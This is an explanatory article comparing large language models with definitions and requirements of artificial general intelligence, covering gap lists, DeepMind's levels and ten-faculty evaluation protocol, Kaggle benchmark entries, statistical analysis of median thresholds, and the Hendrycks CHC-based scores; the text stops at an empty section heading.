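# Comparing large language models with the requirements of artificial general intelligence

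## Language models, AGI and the form of the comparison

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI with broad ability at about the human level or above. No definition is generally accepted, and existing ones differ on how broad the ability must be and which humans set the level. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Gemini, have made AGI a practical question rather than a distant one, because a single model can draft a contract, repair a program and explain a poem. Researchers now compare these models with AGI directly, usually through a gap analysis, which lists the requirements for AGI and checks which ones the models meet.

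These comparisons reach very different results. In September 2026, Musser noted in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others present systems still lack essential faculties. The disagreement is partly about what the models can do, but a good deal of it is about what the comparison is supposed to prove.

### What a language model is

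A language model is a neural network that predicts text. The text enters as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next:

$$p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here the $x$'s are the tokens and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the very large set of numbers that determines what the network does with its input. In training, developers adjust the weights to raise the probability the network gives to the actual next token across an enormous body of text. They usually then train the model further to follow instructions and reason in steps. After that the weights stop changing. To answer a question, the software picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

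In that formula, information can be only in the weights or in the tokens so far, and the context window limits the number of tokens. Something a user told the model last week is in neither place unless somebody puts it back into the window or trains the model on it.

Two later additions make this arrangement less restrictive. First, current models tend to write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps stay in the context window, so the model can build on them. This is a partial remedy. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) object that the model has to put its intermediate states into words because it cannot hold them internally. The second addition is the harness, the software around the model, which can run code, search the web, keep notes in files and call the model hundreds of times in a row. It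 can also copy last week's notes back into the context window.

In a gap analysis, "the model" may mean the network alone or the network plus its harness, and the two can differ a lot in what they achieve. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They acknowledge that this awkwardly makes the same model more or less intelligent depending on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator.

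### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), where he warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could each set off an unstable arms race. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as AI that equals or exceeds the human brain in complexity and speed, acquires general knowledge and reasons with it, and can replace a human intelligence in almost any phase of industrial or military operations. His examples include running a mine, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. Such a system need not copy the brain, be conscious or have any other competence that its work does not require. He expected real systems to be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and to bypass human equivalence as they became more capable.

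The term spread from a separate suggestion by Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI with the provisional title "Real AI". He thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date the suggestion to 2001 and add that he did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel disliked the rival term "strong AI" because it implied that every existing system was "weak" and because it already had a meaning in philosophy. He liked the new term's echo of the *g* factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, but he also had doubts about "general", since no real system is equally good at everything.

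The book's own definition, which Burnell and colleagues quote, requires an AGI to understand and control itself reasonably well, to handle many kinds of complex problem in different settings, and to learn to deal with problems that were unknown to it when its makers built it. Frozen weights count against a system under this definition because it requires this later learning. Gubrud's definition instead depends on which jobs a system can take over, so memory or self-knowledge matters only if some job cannot be done well without it.

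Later definitions have not resolved this split. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, listed several related meanings then in use and proposed a stricter standard, "human-capable" AGI, for a system at least as able as people in every major respect. He avoided the term "human-level" because such a system would be vastly superhuman in some areas, such as multiplying large numbers, which computers already do far better than anyone.

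### Two arguments

Nearly every comparison of language models with AGI comes down to one of two arguments. The negative argument runs:

1. AGI requires X.
2. The model lacks X.
3. Therefore the model is not AGI.

And the positive argument:

1. Any system that has everything on the list X₁, …, Xₙ is AGI.
2. The model has everything on the list.
3. Therefore the model is AGI.

Both arguments are logically valid, so anyone who rejects a conclusion has to reject a premise. But they need different lists. The negative argument needs only one item that AGI requires and the model lacks, even if the rest of the list is incomplete or mistaken. The positive argument needs a complete list and fails if a single requirement is missing. A model can therefore satisfy every item on a gap list without being AGI, if the compiler offered the items only as necessary. Failing a test that somebody proposed as sufficient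 doesn't show that a model isn't AGI, because there may be other ways to qualify.

Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that ten cognitive faculties cover the key capabilities "needed" for a system to be very general and very capable. They make a qualified version of the negative argument, that a system with a serious weakness in one of these faculties will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They do not make the positive argument, and would want further scrutiny before drawing any conclusion even about a system that beat 99 per cent of their human sample on all ten faculties.

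Others do make the comparison. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", and he and Peter Norvig had made the case in a 2023 essay. In effect, his only requirement for AGI is open-endedness. Predicting the next word of any text requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters the task can attempt things nobody trained it for. As Musser explains the view, how general a system is and how intelligent it is are separate dimensions. The first large language models were general although they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow.

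Goertzel replied to this directly in his 2023 paper. He argued that the language models of that year were narrow systems, and that their narrowness was hard to see because their scope was broader than any individual mind's. He preferred to call them "closed-scope", meaning that they could do the tasks exemplified on the internet when they were trained, but were limited to those. People a century ago did not know how to do many of these tasks, and somebody had to invent them. The two sides could agree on every observed behaviour of a 2023 model and still disagree about whether its scope was open, since one counts any request a user can phrase as evidence of openness and the other counts only tasks that humans do not already do. Goertzel's standard is more demanding and much harder to test, because hardly anyone can say with confidence which tasks a training set of that size leaves out. He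 has not changed his mind on the main point. After using Astra, the model that OpenAI released in September 2026, he told Musser that it did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark.

The negative argument also has a weakness in its second premise, that language models lack X, because whether a model lacks a capacity is seldom a yes-or-no matter. Goertzel's section headings describe the models' capacities as "limited", "very limited" and "minimal". Akinrele and colleagues call them brittle, shallow or loosely coupled. We can't tell from these descriptions whether a model falls short of AGI until someone specifies how much of X an AGI must have. Most authors use human ability as the standard, often without saying which people or under what conditions.

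Readers easily mistake the claim that this kind of model will never become AGI for the more modest claim that an existing model is not AGI. The stronger claim is about a line of research, and it needs an extra premise, that the gap comes from the design and that more training or a better harness will not close it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, made the stronger claim in a remark that Goertzel quotes: "On the road to AGI, Large Language Models are an off-ramp." Goertzel's own claim was milder. He thought incremental improvement of language models was not a viable route to human-level AGI with realistic amounts of computing power, though the models might serve as one component of a larger system. He rested his case on the overall pattern of failures, and warned that any particular failure he described might well have shrunk by the time people read about it. This is a sensible way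 to defend a claim about a whole class of systems, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because people can still disagree about whether the pattern remains however many failures are fixed.

### Three senses of "requires"

Much of the trouble in the negative argument comes from the ambiguity of its first premise, "AGI requires X." This can mean that X is part of the definition of AGI, or that X is causally necessary, so that no system could have broad competence without it. More weakly, it can mean that X is a useful sign of broad competence and its absence a reason for doubt.

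The claim that general intelligence requires language could be a definition, a causal claim or a claim that language is a good sign of general intelligence. Musser notes that some people with brain damage can no longer understand or speak words but still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. If the claim is a definition, these people no longer have general intelligence, and most of us would reject the definition before accepting that. No experiment could settle whether the definition is right. If the claim is causal, these people are direct evidence against it, at least for the abilities they kept. The evidence is incomplete, because an adult may have needed language to learn mathematics but no longer need it to do mathematics. If the claim is only that language is a good sign of general intelligence, these people are exceptions, and the sign may still be reliable for most people.

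Language is a distinct faculty in people, but Agüera y Arcas says that language models have no clean separation between linguistic ability and reasoning. If he is right, damage that removed a model's grasp of language would also remove its mathematical ability. Language would then be causally necessary for broad competence in models, even though people can have some of that competence without it. A causal claim therefore always concerns a particular kind of system. Observing that people need X, or that clever people tend to have X, does not establish what a machine needs. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this about their own ten faculties, noting that some aspects of human cognition may not be relevant to artificial systems, which may also have processes that people lack.

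The sense also determines what would count as a rebuttal. Continual learning, the ability to acquire and keep new knowledge after the main training has ended, is an example. Under the definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, a system that cannot learn new kinds of problem is not AGI, so its other achievements would not be a rebuttal. Gubrud's definition depends only on what a system can do, so continual learning would not be a requirement if a system with frozen weights and a good set of notes could run a mine, fly an aeroplane and plan a battle. Akinrele and colleagues make a causal claim, that long-term autonomous behaviour requires keeping an internal state across interactions. A single system that behaved autonomously for months without such a state would refute it.

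The meaning of "requirement" can change during an argument without anybody noticing. An author may propose that X is causally necessary for general intelligence, and a system may then succeed without X. The original prediction has then failed. If the author replies that the success was not real general intelligence because X was missing, they have made X part of the definition.

### The gap lists

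The best-known early assessment, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (Bubeck and colleagues, 2023), was fairly optimistic. It came from Microsoft researchers with early access to GPT-4, which OpenAI released the same year. Goertzel observed that claiming sparks of AGI is weaker than claiming AGI, but stronger than what researchers usually put in print.

LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, predates GPT-4. In its abstract, reproduced in Benzon's *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun asks how machines could learn as efficiently as humans and animals, how they could learn to reason and plan, and how they could learn representations at several levels of abstraction, so as to predict and plan over several time horizons. He proposes combining a predictive world model, which anticipates how the world will change, with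 behaviour driven by intrinsic motivation. In slides for a colloquium in April of that year, LeCun (2022) divided the work among modules. One estimates the present state of the world, another predicts future states, a "cost" module computes something like discomfort, and an "actor" searches for the best sequence of actions. The abstract gives the goal as "autonomous intelligent agents" and does not mention AGI, so treating the paper as a list of requirements for AGI is an interpretation added by whoever cites it that way.

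Goertzel's 2023 list is the most critical. After a section on the models' surprisingly competent everyday ethical reasoning, he listed their weaknesses: hallucination (confidently inventing things, such as nonexistent books) together with a poor connection between words and things, limited world-modelling, very limited theory of mind (grasping what others believe and want), limited multi-step reasoning, banality, lack of self-direction, and basic computational limits. He blamed hallucination on the training objective, because a model trained to continue text plausibly will do so even when it has no true answer to give.

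Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, gave a much shorter list of missing capabilities at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums*, he named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency. He described systems as inconsistent because they could reach gold-medal standard at international mathematics competitions but still made simple errors when a question was worded differently. NDTV was summarising spoken remarks, which gave his opinion but no measurements.

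The longest and most recent list comes from Akinrele and colleagues at the University of Alabama, who in August 2026 sorted the gaps into five components with three parts each. The components are persistent state modelling, goal-directed autonomy, self-monitoring and control, environment interaction, and learning and adaptation. The paper is a narrative survey with no tests of its own, and some of its evidence is old for the field. For instance, its main evidence of poor belief revision is a benchmark published in 2024.

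The table below records the gaps that each list names explicitly. A dash means only that the list has no entry for that ability, though its author may still think it important.

| Requirement | LeCun, 2022 | Goertzel, 2023 | Hassabis, February 2026 | Akinrele and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning or long reasoning | Reasoning and planning over several time horizons | Complex multi-step reasoning | Strategies that span years | Planning and adaptation |
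| World model or grounding | Predictive world model | Symbol grounding, world-modelling | – | World modelling |
| Goals of its own | Intrinsic motivation | Self-directedness and autonomy | – | Goal formulation |
| Learning after training | – | – | Continual learning | Continual learning, policy adaptation, safe knowledge updates |
| Consistency | – | – | Across wordings of a question | Of beliefs and commitments over time |
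| Noticing error or ignorance | – | Hallucination, telling reality from invention | – | Error monitoring, uncertainty, abstention |
| Efficient learning | As efficient as humans and animals | – | – | – |
| Several levels of abstraction | Yes | – | – | – |
| Theory of mind | – | Yes | – | – |
| Creativity | – | Yes | – | – |
| Basic computational limits | – | Yes | – | – |
| Persistent memory | – | – | – | Yes |
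| Keeping to a goal | – | – | – | Yes |
| Use of tools and feedback | – | – | – | Yes |

Planning is the only row with four entries, but it groups together quite different requirements. A multi-step reasoning puzzle takes minutes and a strategy in Hassabis's sense takes years, so a model could close the gap Goertzel described without closing the one Hassabis described. "Consistency" likewise covers two different things. Persistent memory has more support than its row suggests, because Hassabis's complaint about continual learning has the same root, which is that a model's weights do not change in use. The single-entry rows also reflect concerns that others share. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, raised efficient learning again in September 2026, when he told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet.

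The recurring rows probably provide little independent confirmation of the gaps. Three of the four lists come from people with a design to offer, and the gaps they list tend to match the parts of the design. LeCun proposes a world model and a cost module to answer questions he posed himself. Goertzel, who works on the OpenCog project, discussed its Hyperon architecture as a way to build language models into something larger. Akinrele and colleagues propose a six-component architecture and print a table that assigns each component to the gap it fills. The gaps may still be real, since an engineer who sees a real gap will naturally design something to fill it. But matching gaps to components makes it easy to confuse lacking an ability with lacking a part.

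In their entry on memory, for example, they grant that add-on memory systems substantially improve what a model retains and retrieves. Their remaining objection is that the memory stays largely external to the model and does not form a continuously evolving cognitive state. This objection is about where the memory is. Burnell and colleagues chose to ignore such matters and consider only what a system can accomplish, and Gubrud would have had no interest in them either. To establish that the location matters, one has to show that a person can do something with an internal memory that a system that keeps its memory in files cannot.

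## Levels of performance and comparison with a sample of people

To show that people can do something a system cannot, a researcher has to choose which people to compare it with and how many of them it must match. Google DeepMind has proposed two ways to do this. Its 2023 paper ranks a system against adults who have the skill being tested, while its 2026 paper ranks it against one broad sample of adults, so the same test result can look good under one proposal and poor under the other.

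### The grid in "Levels of AGI"

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) began *Position*, a paper that most researchers call "Levels of AGI", by asking what each of nine existing definitions left out. Legg and Goertzel's early description of AGI, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Mustafa Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test", which gives an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million, sets a definite task but rewards only profit. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a critic of language models, proposed five tasks, including writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Morris and colleagues replied that failing some of these may show that a system isn't AGI, but passing all five might not show that it is.

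"Levels of AGI" proposes a grid with two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance.

| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system | General systems, as rated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Services that pass tasks to people, such as Mechanical Turk |
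| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None yet |

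A system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90 per cent of the group. The group contains only adults who have the relevant skill, so it changes with the task. For English writing, it consists of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Level 1 has no percentile, and the paper does not define how much better than an unskilled person "somewhat better" is.

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "Emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, which made them "Emerging AGI" overall. The researchers made this rating by judgement and describe the placement of systems in the grid as approximate.

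Several rival definitions of AGI correspond to different levels in the grid. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that the chatbots of 2023 already were AGI fits the "Emerging" level. Legg's description fits "Competent", which Morris and colleagues consider the closest match to what most people have meant by AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter, which they place at "Exceptional", requires a highly autonomous system that does better than people at most work of economic value. Part of the dispute over whether chatbots are AGI is therefore about which level the term refers to.

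The September 2025 version of the paper renamed Level 4, originally "Virtuoso", but kept the 2023 ratings, which are a poor guide to current systems. The paper listed mathematics as one of two weaknesses, but by February 2026 Hassabis was crediting systems with gold-medal standard in international competitions. That alone doesn't make the newer systems "Competent AGI", because the level depends on performance across most tasks.

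### Six principles and a missing test

The grid follows six principles. A definition of AGI should:

1. concern what a system can do and not the process by which it does it;
2. include both generality and performance;
3. cover cognitive and metacognitive tasks but not require physical ones;
4. depend on what a system could do and not on whether anyone has put it to use;
5. rely on tasks that people value in real life;
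6. describe a path with several stages instead of one finishing line.

The first principle removes consciousness and human-like understanding from the requirements, but the third keeps some others. These include what the paper calls metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill and knowing when to ask a person for help. The authors call such abilities "key prerequisites" for generality. They include learning because, they argue, nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. A system prepared well enough to cope without learning would count against this causal claim.

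The fourth principle separates ability from use. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because it drew better than most people, but thought it might be only "Competent" in practice because most users could not write the prompts needed to get its best work. They also rated autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts alone. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people still decide how much to allow. Lack of self-direction, which Goertzel listed as a gap, as did Akinrele and colleagues, would not by itself lower a system's performance level.

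The paper does not contain a test. It leaves open which tasks make up generality, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. The authors wanted many institutions and disciplines to help build the test, and they thought testers should keep adding new tasks because no list could cover everything a general system might do.

Morris and colleagues write that to show a system is not AGI at a given level, one only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. But they also expect the share of tasks a system must pass to be very high, though less than 100 per cent, because individual people's abilities are uneven too and we still consider them generally intelligent. If the share were 95 per cent, finding one ordinary task the system could not do would not show that it fell short of the level.

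It is also not obvious how to count tasks. Mathematics could count as one task or forty, and a system that is good at mathematics but bad at conversation would score much higher if it counted as forty. "Most cognitive tasks" has no definite meaning until someone divides cognition into parts and gives each part a weight.

### Ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues, who include three authors of the 2023 paper, made such a division in March 2026. They took it from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight of their ten faculties are basic:

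- **Perception:** taking in and processing sensory information.
- **Generation:** producing speech, text, movements or actions on a computer.
- **Attention:** concentrating on what matters and ignoring the rest.
- **Learning:** acquiring new knowledge and skills.
- **Memory:** storing and retrieving information over time.
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions.
- **Metacognition:** knowing about one's own thinking, and monitoring and controlling it.
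- **Executive functions:** planning, holding back an impulse, and switching between ways of thinking.

The other two are composite: they use several basic faculties together. Problem solving is finding effective solutions within a particular field, and social cognition is interpreting social information and responding appropriately.

Like the 2023 paper, the taxonomy is meant to apply regardless of how a system works, and its treatment of memory follows this rule well. Psychologists distinguish short-term from long-term memory, but Burnell and colleagues regard these as mechanisms of the human brain and propose testing only how much a system retains, for how long and how accurately. Although a language model takes in text as tokens and a person has to see or feel it, they ask that an AGI understand a passage at least as well as a person reading it.

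The taxonomy does not follow the rule everywhere. Under its entry on reasoning, automatic pattern matching would not typically count, which is a condition on the process. Two systems could therefore give the same correct answers and only one be credited with reasoning. The taxonomy also lists generating internal thoughts as an ability, though it states that thoughts may be difficult or impossible to evaluate. It includes control of a body or robotic parts as well, although the 2023 paper had made physical tasks optional. Test designers will have to decide whether a system without a body fails that item or skips it.

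The paper acknowledges that the faculties overlap. Learning and memory are especially hard to separate. If a system recalls its old knowledge perfectly but can't update it, the paper calls this a failure of learning, and if it learns something and later loses it, a failure of memory. Composite faculties overlap by design, so one weakness can look like two. For example, a system that plans badly will score low on executive functions and probably on problem solving as well.

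### From test scores to a profile

In the evaluation protocol, researchers test the system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks to people and compare the results to make a cognitive profile.

Each task should test a particular ability, so that a low score shows where the weakness is. The test items should be private, because a system that has seen the answers can score well without having the ability. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people, since machines sometimes fail those, and others should reach the limits of human ability. The tasks should include multiple choice and open answers, text and images, and single and repeated turns, because quirks of one format can raise or lower a score.

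The human baseline is a demographically representative sample of adults, except that all of them have at least an upper secondary education (roughly a high-school diploma). Burnell and colleagues wanted to capture the full range of human ability, but also to predict how systems would perform in real situations, many of which require knowledge that people acquire through schooling and in adult life. The people get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the system.

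The profile then gives the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms in each faculty. This requires one score per faculty. The simplest way to compute it is to combine the results of all the tasks for that faculty. The paper suggests that item response theory may be more informative. This statistical method estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, so success on a hard question is stronger evidence of ability than success on an easy one. The two methods can rank the same system differently.

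Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system that scores below the median (the middle score of the sample) on one or more of the ten faculties "shows significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. The first profile covers a very wide range of systems, from one that is poor at everything to one at the 99th percentile on nine faculties and the 49th on the tenth. Identifying the third profile requires a large sample, because among 100 people the 99th percentile depends on the scores of one or two.

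Burnell and colleagues also list three main sources of uncertainty. First, the tasks may be poor or too alike. Second, the tasks may lack construct validity, either because they fail to isolate the faculty they are meant to test or because the system has seen them before. This problem may be worse when a test made for people is given to a machine. Third, results depend partly on chance, because a model picks its words partly at random and can do a long task well once and badly the next time. Burnell and colleagues want every profile to state how uncertain its figures are.

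All three published profiles and the human scores in the charts are hypothetical. The paper did not test any systems or people. It says that existing benchmarks cover problem solving, perception and world knowledge fairly well but leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. It adds that many of the good benchmarks are public, so they may already be in the training data.

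### Results since March 2026

DeepMind tried to fill the gaps with a public contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Burnell and colleagues announced that entrants would have from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to design tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition, with $200,000 in prizes. The contest has produced new tests, but nobody appears to have published a profile comparing a real system with the framework's specified sample of people on all ten faculties.

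*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, an undated post by zxsimon, describes Turn Bench, one of the winning entries for a prize for executive functions. It has two kinds of simple game. In the farm games, a player collects resources or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them, and the goal changes partway through. In the battle games, the player has to discover which creatures beat which, and the answer may also change. In one failure, a Claude Haiku model spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time, and kept building after writing that this had been a critical mistake.

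The human comparison used five people, who found the battle games trivial. This is good evidence that the games are easy for some people, but a sample of five is too small to show where a system falls in the distribution of human performance, because the system can only beat between zero and five of them. zxsimon argues that a good test should either closely resemble the real use or give stable results when the prompt and context change, and concedes that Turn Bench does neither.

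GAUGE, a test of metacognition, won one of the four grand prizes, according to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer, Eros Innovation. GAUGE checks whether a model judges its own confidence accurately and declines to answer when unsure. The researchers tried it on eight models with questions from mathematics, logic and general knowledge. The press release reports no scores and no human baseline.

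Another entry shows why even precise scores need a human baseline. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes a planning test in which a model assigns employees to shifts. Software computes the best possible schedule, and the model is scored from 0 to 100 on how close it comes. The average over all models fell from 81.5 on small problems to 28.6 on large ones, and the leader, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 100 to 53.8. The entry reports no results for people, but a person without software might score far below 53.8 on the largest problems, which have 3,360 slots. The leading model would then be above the human median on a task that it does badly.

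DeepMind returned to chance variation in November 2026 with Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 prompts. *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026), written by a co-author of the ten-faculty framework, announced it as a test of reliability. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), it measures whether a model answers simple everyday questions correctly every time and not just once. This is a useful addition because an average hides the difference. A model that gets every question right nine times in ten has the same average as one that always gets the same tenth of the questions wrong, but only the second model's errors are predictable enough for a user to learn to avoid them.

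### Which people?

The two DeepMind papers compare AI systems with different groups of people. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who in 2025 proposed a score based on ten human abilities, use a third standard, a "well-educated adult", which does not specify an exact group.

Suppose a system scores 70 out of 100 on a test of understanding contracts. The human figures in this table are invented, and the percentages assume that each group's scores follow a bell curve.

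| Reference group | Invented average (standard deviation) | Share the system beats | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative adults with at least upper secondary education | 55 (15) | 84% | Well above the median |
| University graduates, as one reading of "well-educated adult" | 67 (12) | 60% | Slightly above the median |
| Adults who work with contracts | 78 (10) | 21% | Below "Competent" |

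The system is the same in every row. A company could truthfully announce that its model reads contracts better than five out of six adults, and a critic could also be right that it reads them worse than most people who do this for a living.

The gap between the general population and skilled adults depends on how rare the skill is and what counts as having it. Almost every adult can follow a simple story, so the two groups are nearly the same for that task. Hardly anyone in a British or American sample can read Finnish, so a system that understood a few words would score above the median of the broad sample but below every Finnish reader. The 2023 paper's only worked example of being skilled, fluency and literacy for English writing, sets a fairly low bar. If being skilled at mathematics means being able to do sums, skilled adults are close to the general population, but if it means being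 able to write proofs, "Competent" is a very high standard.

The schemes also differ in whom they compare a system with, which the table can't show. In the 2023 scheme the comparison group changes from task to task, so "Competent AGI" does not describe any particular person. Someone may be a median translator or a median programmer, but nobody belongs to the skilled group for most cognitive tasks, let alone reaches the median of each group. A system that did would have a far broader range of skills than any individual. The 2026 protocol gives all the tasks to the same sample, so one can compare a system with a person across the whole set, though this comparison is less simple than the profiles suggest.

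### Above the median on all ten

By definition, half the sample is above the median on any one faculty. If the ten faculties were independent, so that a person's score on one told us nothing about the others, the share of people above all ten medians would be

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}$$

or about one person in a thousand. But the faculties are not independent. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is the observation behind the *g* factor, and Burnell and colleagues' faculties overlap as well. Correlation raises the share, because the people above one median are then more often the same people who are above the next.

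A simple model shows by how much. Let each of a person's ten scores be the sum of a general part $G$, which is the same for all ten faculties, and a specific part $S_i$, which is different for each. All of these parts are independent draws from one bell curve centred on zero. Any two scores then have a correlation of 0.5. The person is above all ten medians if

$$G + S_i > 0 \quad \text{for every } i$$

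which is the same as saying that $-G$ is smaller than every one of the ten specific parts. Since the curve is symmetrical, $-G$ is just another draw from it. That makes eleven independent draws, each equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability is exactly 1 in 11. Giving the general part more or less weight produces the other rows.

| Correlation between any two faculties | Share of people above all ten medians |
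|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% (1 in 1,024) |
| 0.3 | about 4% |
| 0.5 | 9% (1 in 11) |
| 0.7 | about 17% |
| 1 | 50% |

The true correlations will remain unknown until someone tests the sample, but unless they are perfect, fewer than half the people will reach all ten medians. At a correlation of 0.5, ten people in eleven would fall below at least one median, and under the framework a system with their scores would count as having significant cognitive weaknesses. So the ten medians together do not describe a typical person, who is good at some things and worse at others. Many people manage despite their weaknesses by choosing work that suits them and getting help with the rest.

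Measurement error makes the standard even harder to meet. Suppose a system is above the median on all ten faculties, but has a 10 per cent chance of scoring below the median on each test by bad luck. If the errors are independent, it will pass all ten tests only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent, of the time.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system above all ten medians can match the cognitive capabilities of "at least 50% of the human sample". This is true by definition for each faculty separately, although the system doesn't outperform the same half of the sample at reasoning and at social cognition. The claim is also roughly true of overall ability, because in the model above, a system exactly at every median has an average score across the faculties that falls in the middle of the sample.

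If a system is exactly at the median on each of ten faculties, far more than half the people are still better than it at something. The exceptions are the people below the median on all ten, who are 1 in 1,024 if the faculties are independent and 1 in 11 at a correlation of 0.5. To match half the sample on every faculty, a system would need to reach about the 93rd percentile on each if the faculties were independent, since $0.93^{10}$ is about one half, and about the 86th at a correlation of 0.5. Even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would leave nearly one person in ten with some advantage if the faculties were independent, and fewer if they were correlated.

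Under Gubrud's job-based definition of AGI, these advantages matter a great deal, because people tend to take jobs that use their strengths and employers select them for those strengths. A system at the median in social cognition would do better than half the sample, but probably worse than most nurses or negotiators. The broad sample can show that a system has no unusual weakness, but the skilled adults of the 2023 paper are a better comparison for judging whether it could replace nurses.

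## Scoring ten human abilities

DeepMind published its ten-faculty framework without testing a real system. Five months earlier, in *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) had proposed a different list of ten abilities and used it to score GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, on a scale where 100 per cent is AGI.

The paper has 33 authors, including Gary Marcus, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the list. It defines AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth and depth, at least equal those of a well-educated adult. The standard is one adult, not the pooled knowledge of all educated people. The definition excludes economic value because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

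Most of the gap lists described earlier are presented only as requirements for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues also claim that a system with every item on their list is AGI. But they concede that the list is not exhaustive, which makes it doubtful that a system scoring 100 per cent would be AGI. A system scoring 57 per cent would still lack abilities they consider necessary.

### From a theory of human abilities to a list of ten

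The list comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a hierarchy of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. They mainly used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at spotting the rule in a row of shapes are also good at number series, a single ability may explain both. The hierarchy has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction, at the bottom.

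Hendrycks and colleagues formed their ten abilities, each worth ten points, from the broad abilities in CHC theory, leaving out physical and sensory ones such as smell, touch and control of movement. The theory doesn't say that there are exactly ten broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one of McGrew's own tables has 16.

| Ability | Examples of what a model has to do | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
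|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer questions on science, history and popular culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understand a manual, write an essay, find typing errors | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a new pattern, plan a trip | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Hold and rearrange words, sounds or images | 2 | 4 |
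| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil in a minute, avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise and generate images, rotate shapes mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech, speak naturally, judge a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, compare and react quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

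An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 58 per cent, which is why both figures are in circulation.

The list has no entry for social skill but divides it among other abilities, with theory of mind under reasoning and the recognition of facial expressions under vision. Metacognition and attention, two of DeepMind's faculties, also lack their own entries, and choosing one's own goals is absent from the list. The sample questions are in English, and many of those on culture are about the United States.

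### How a model earns its points

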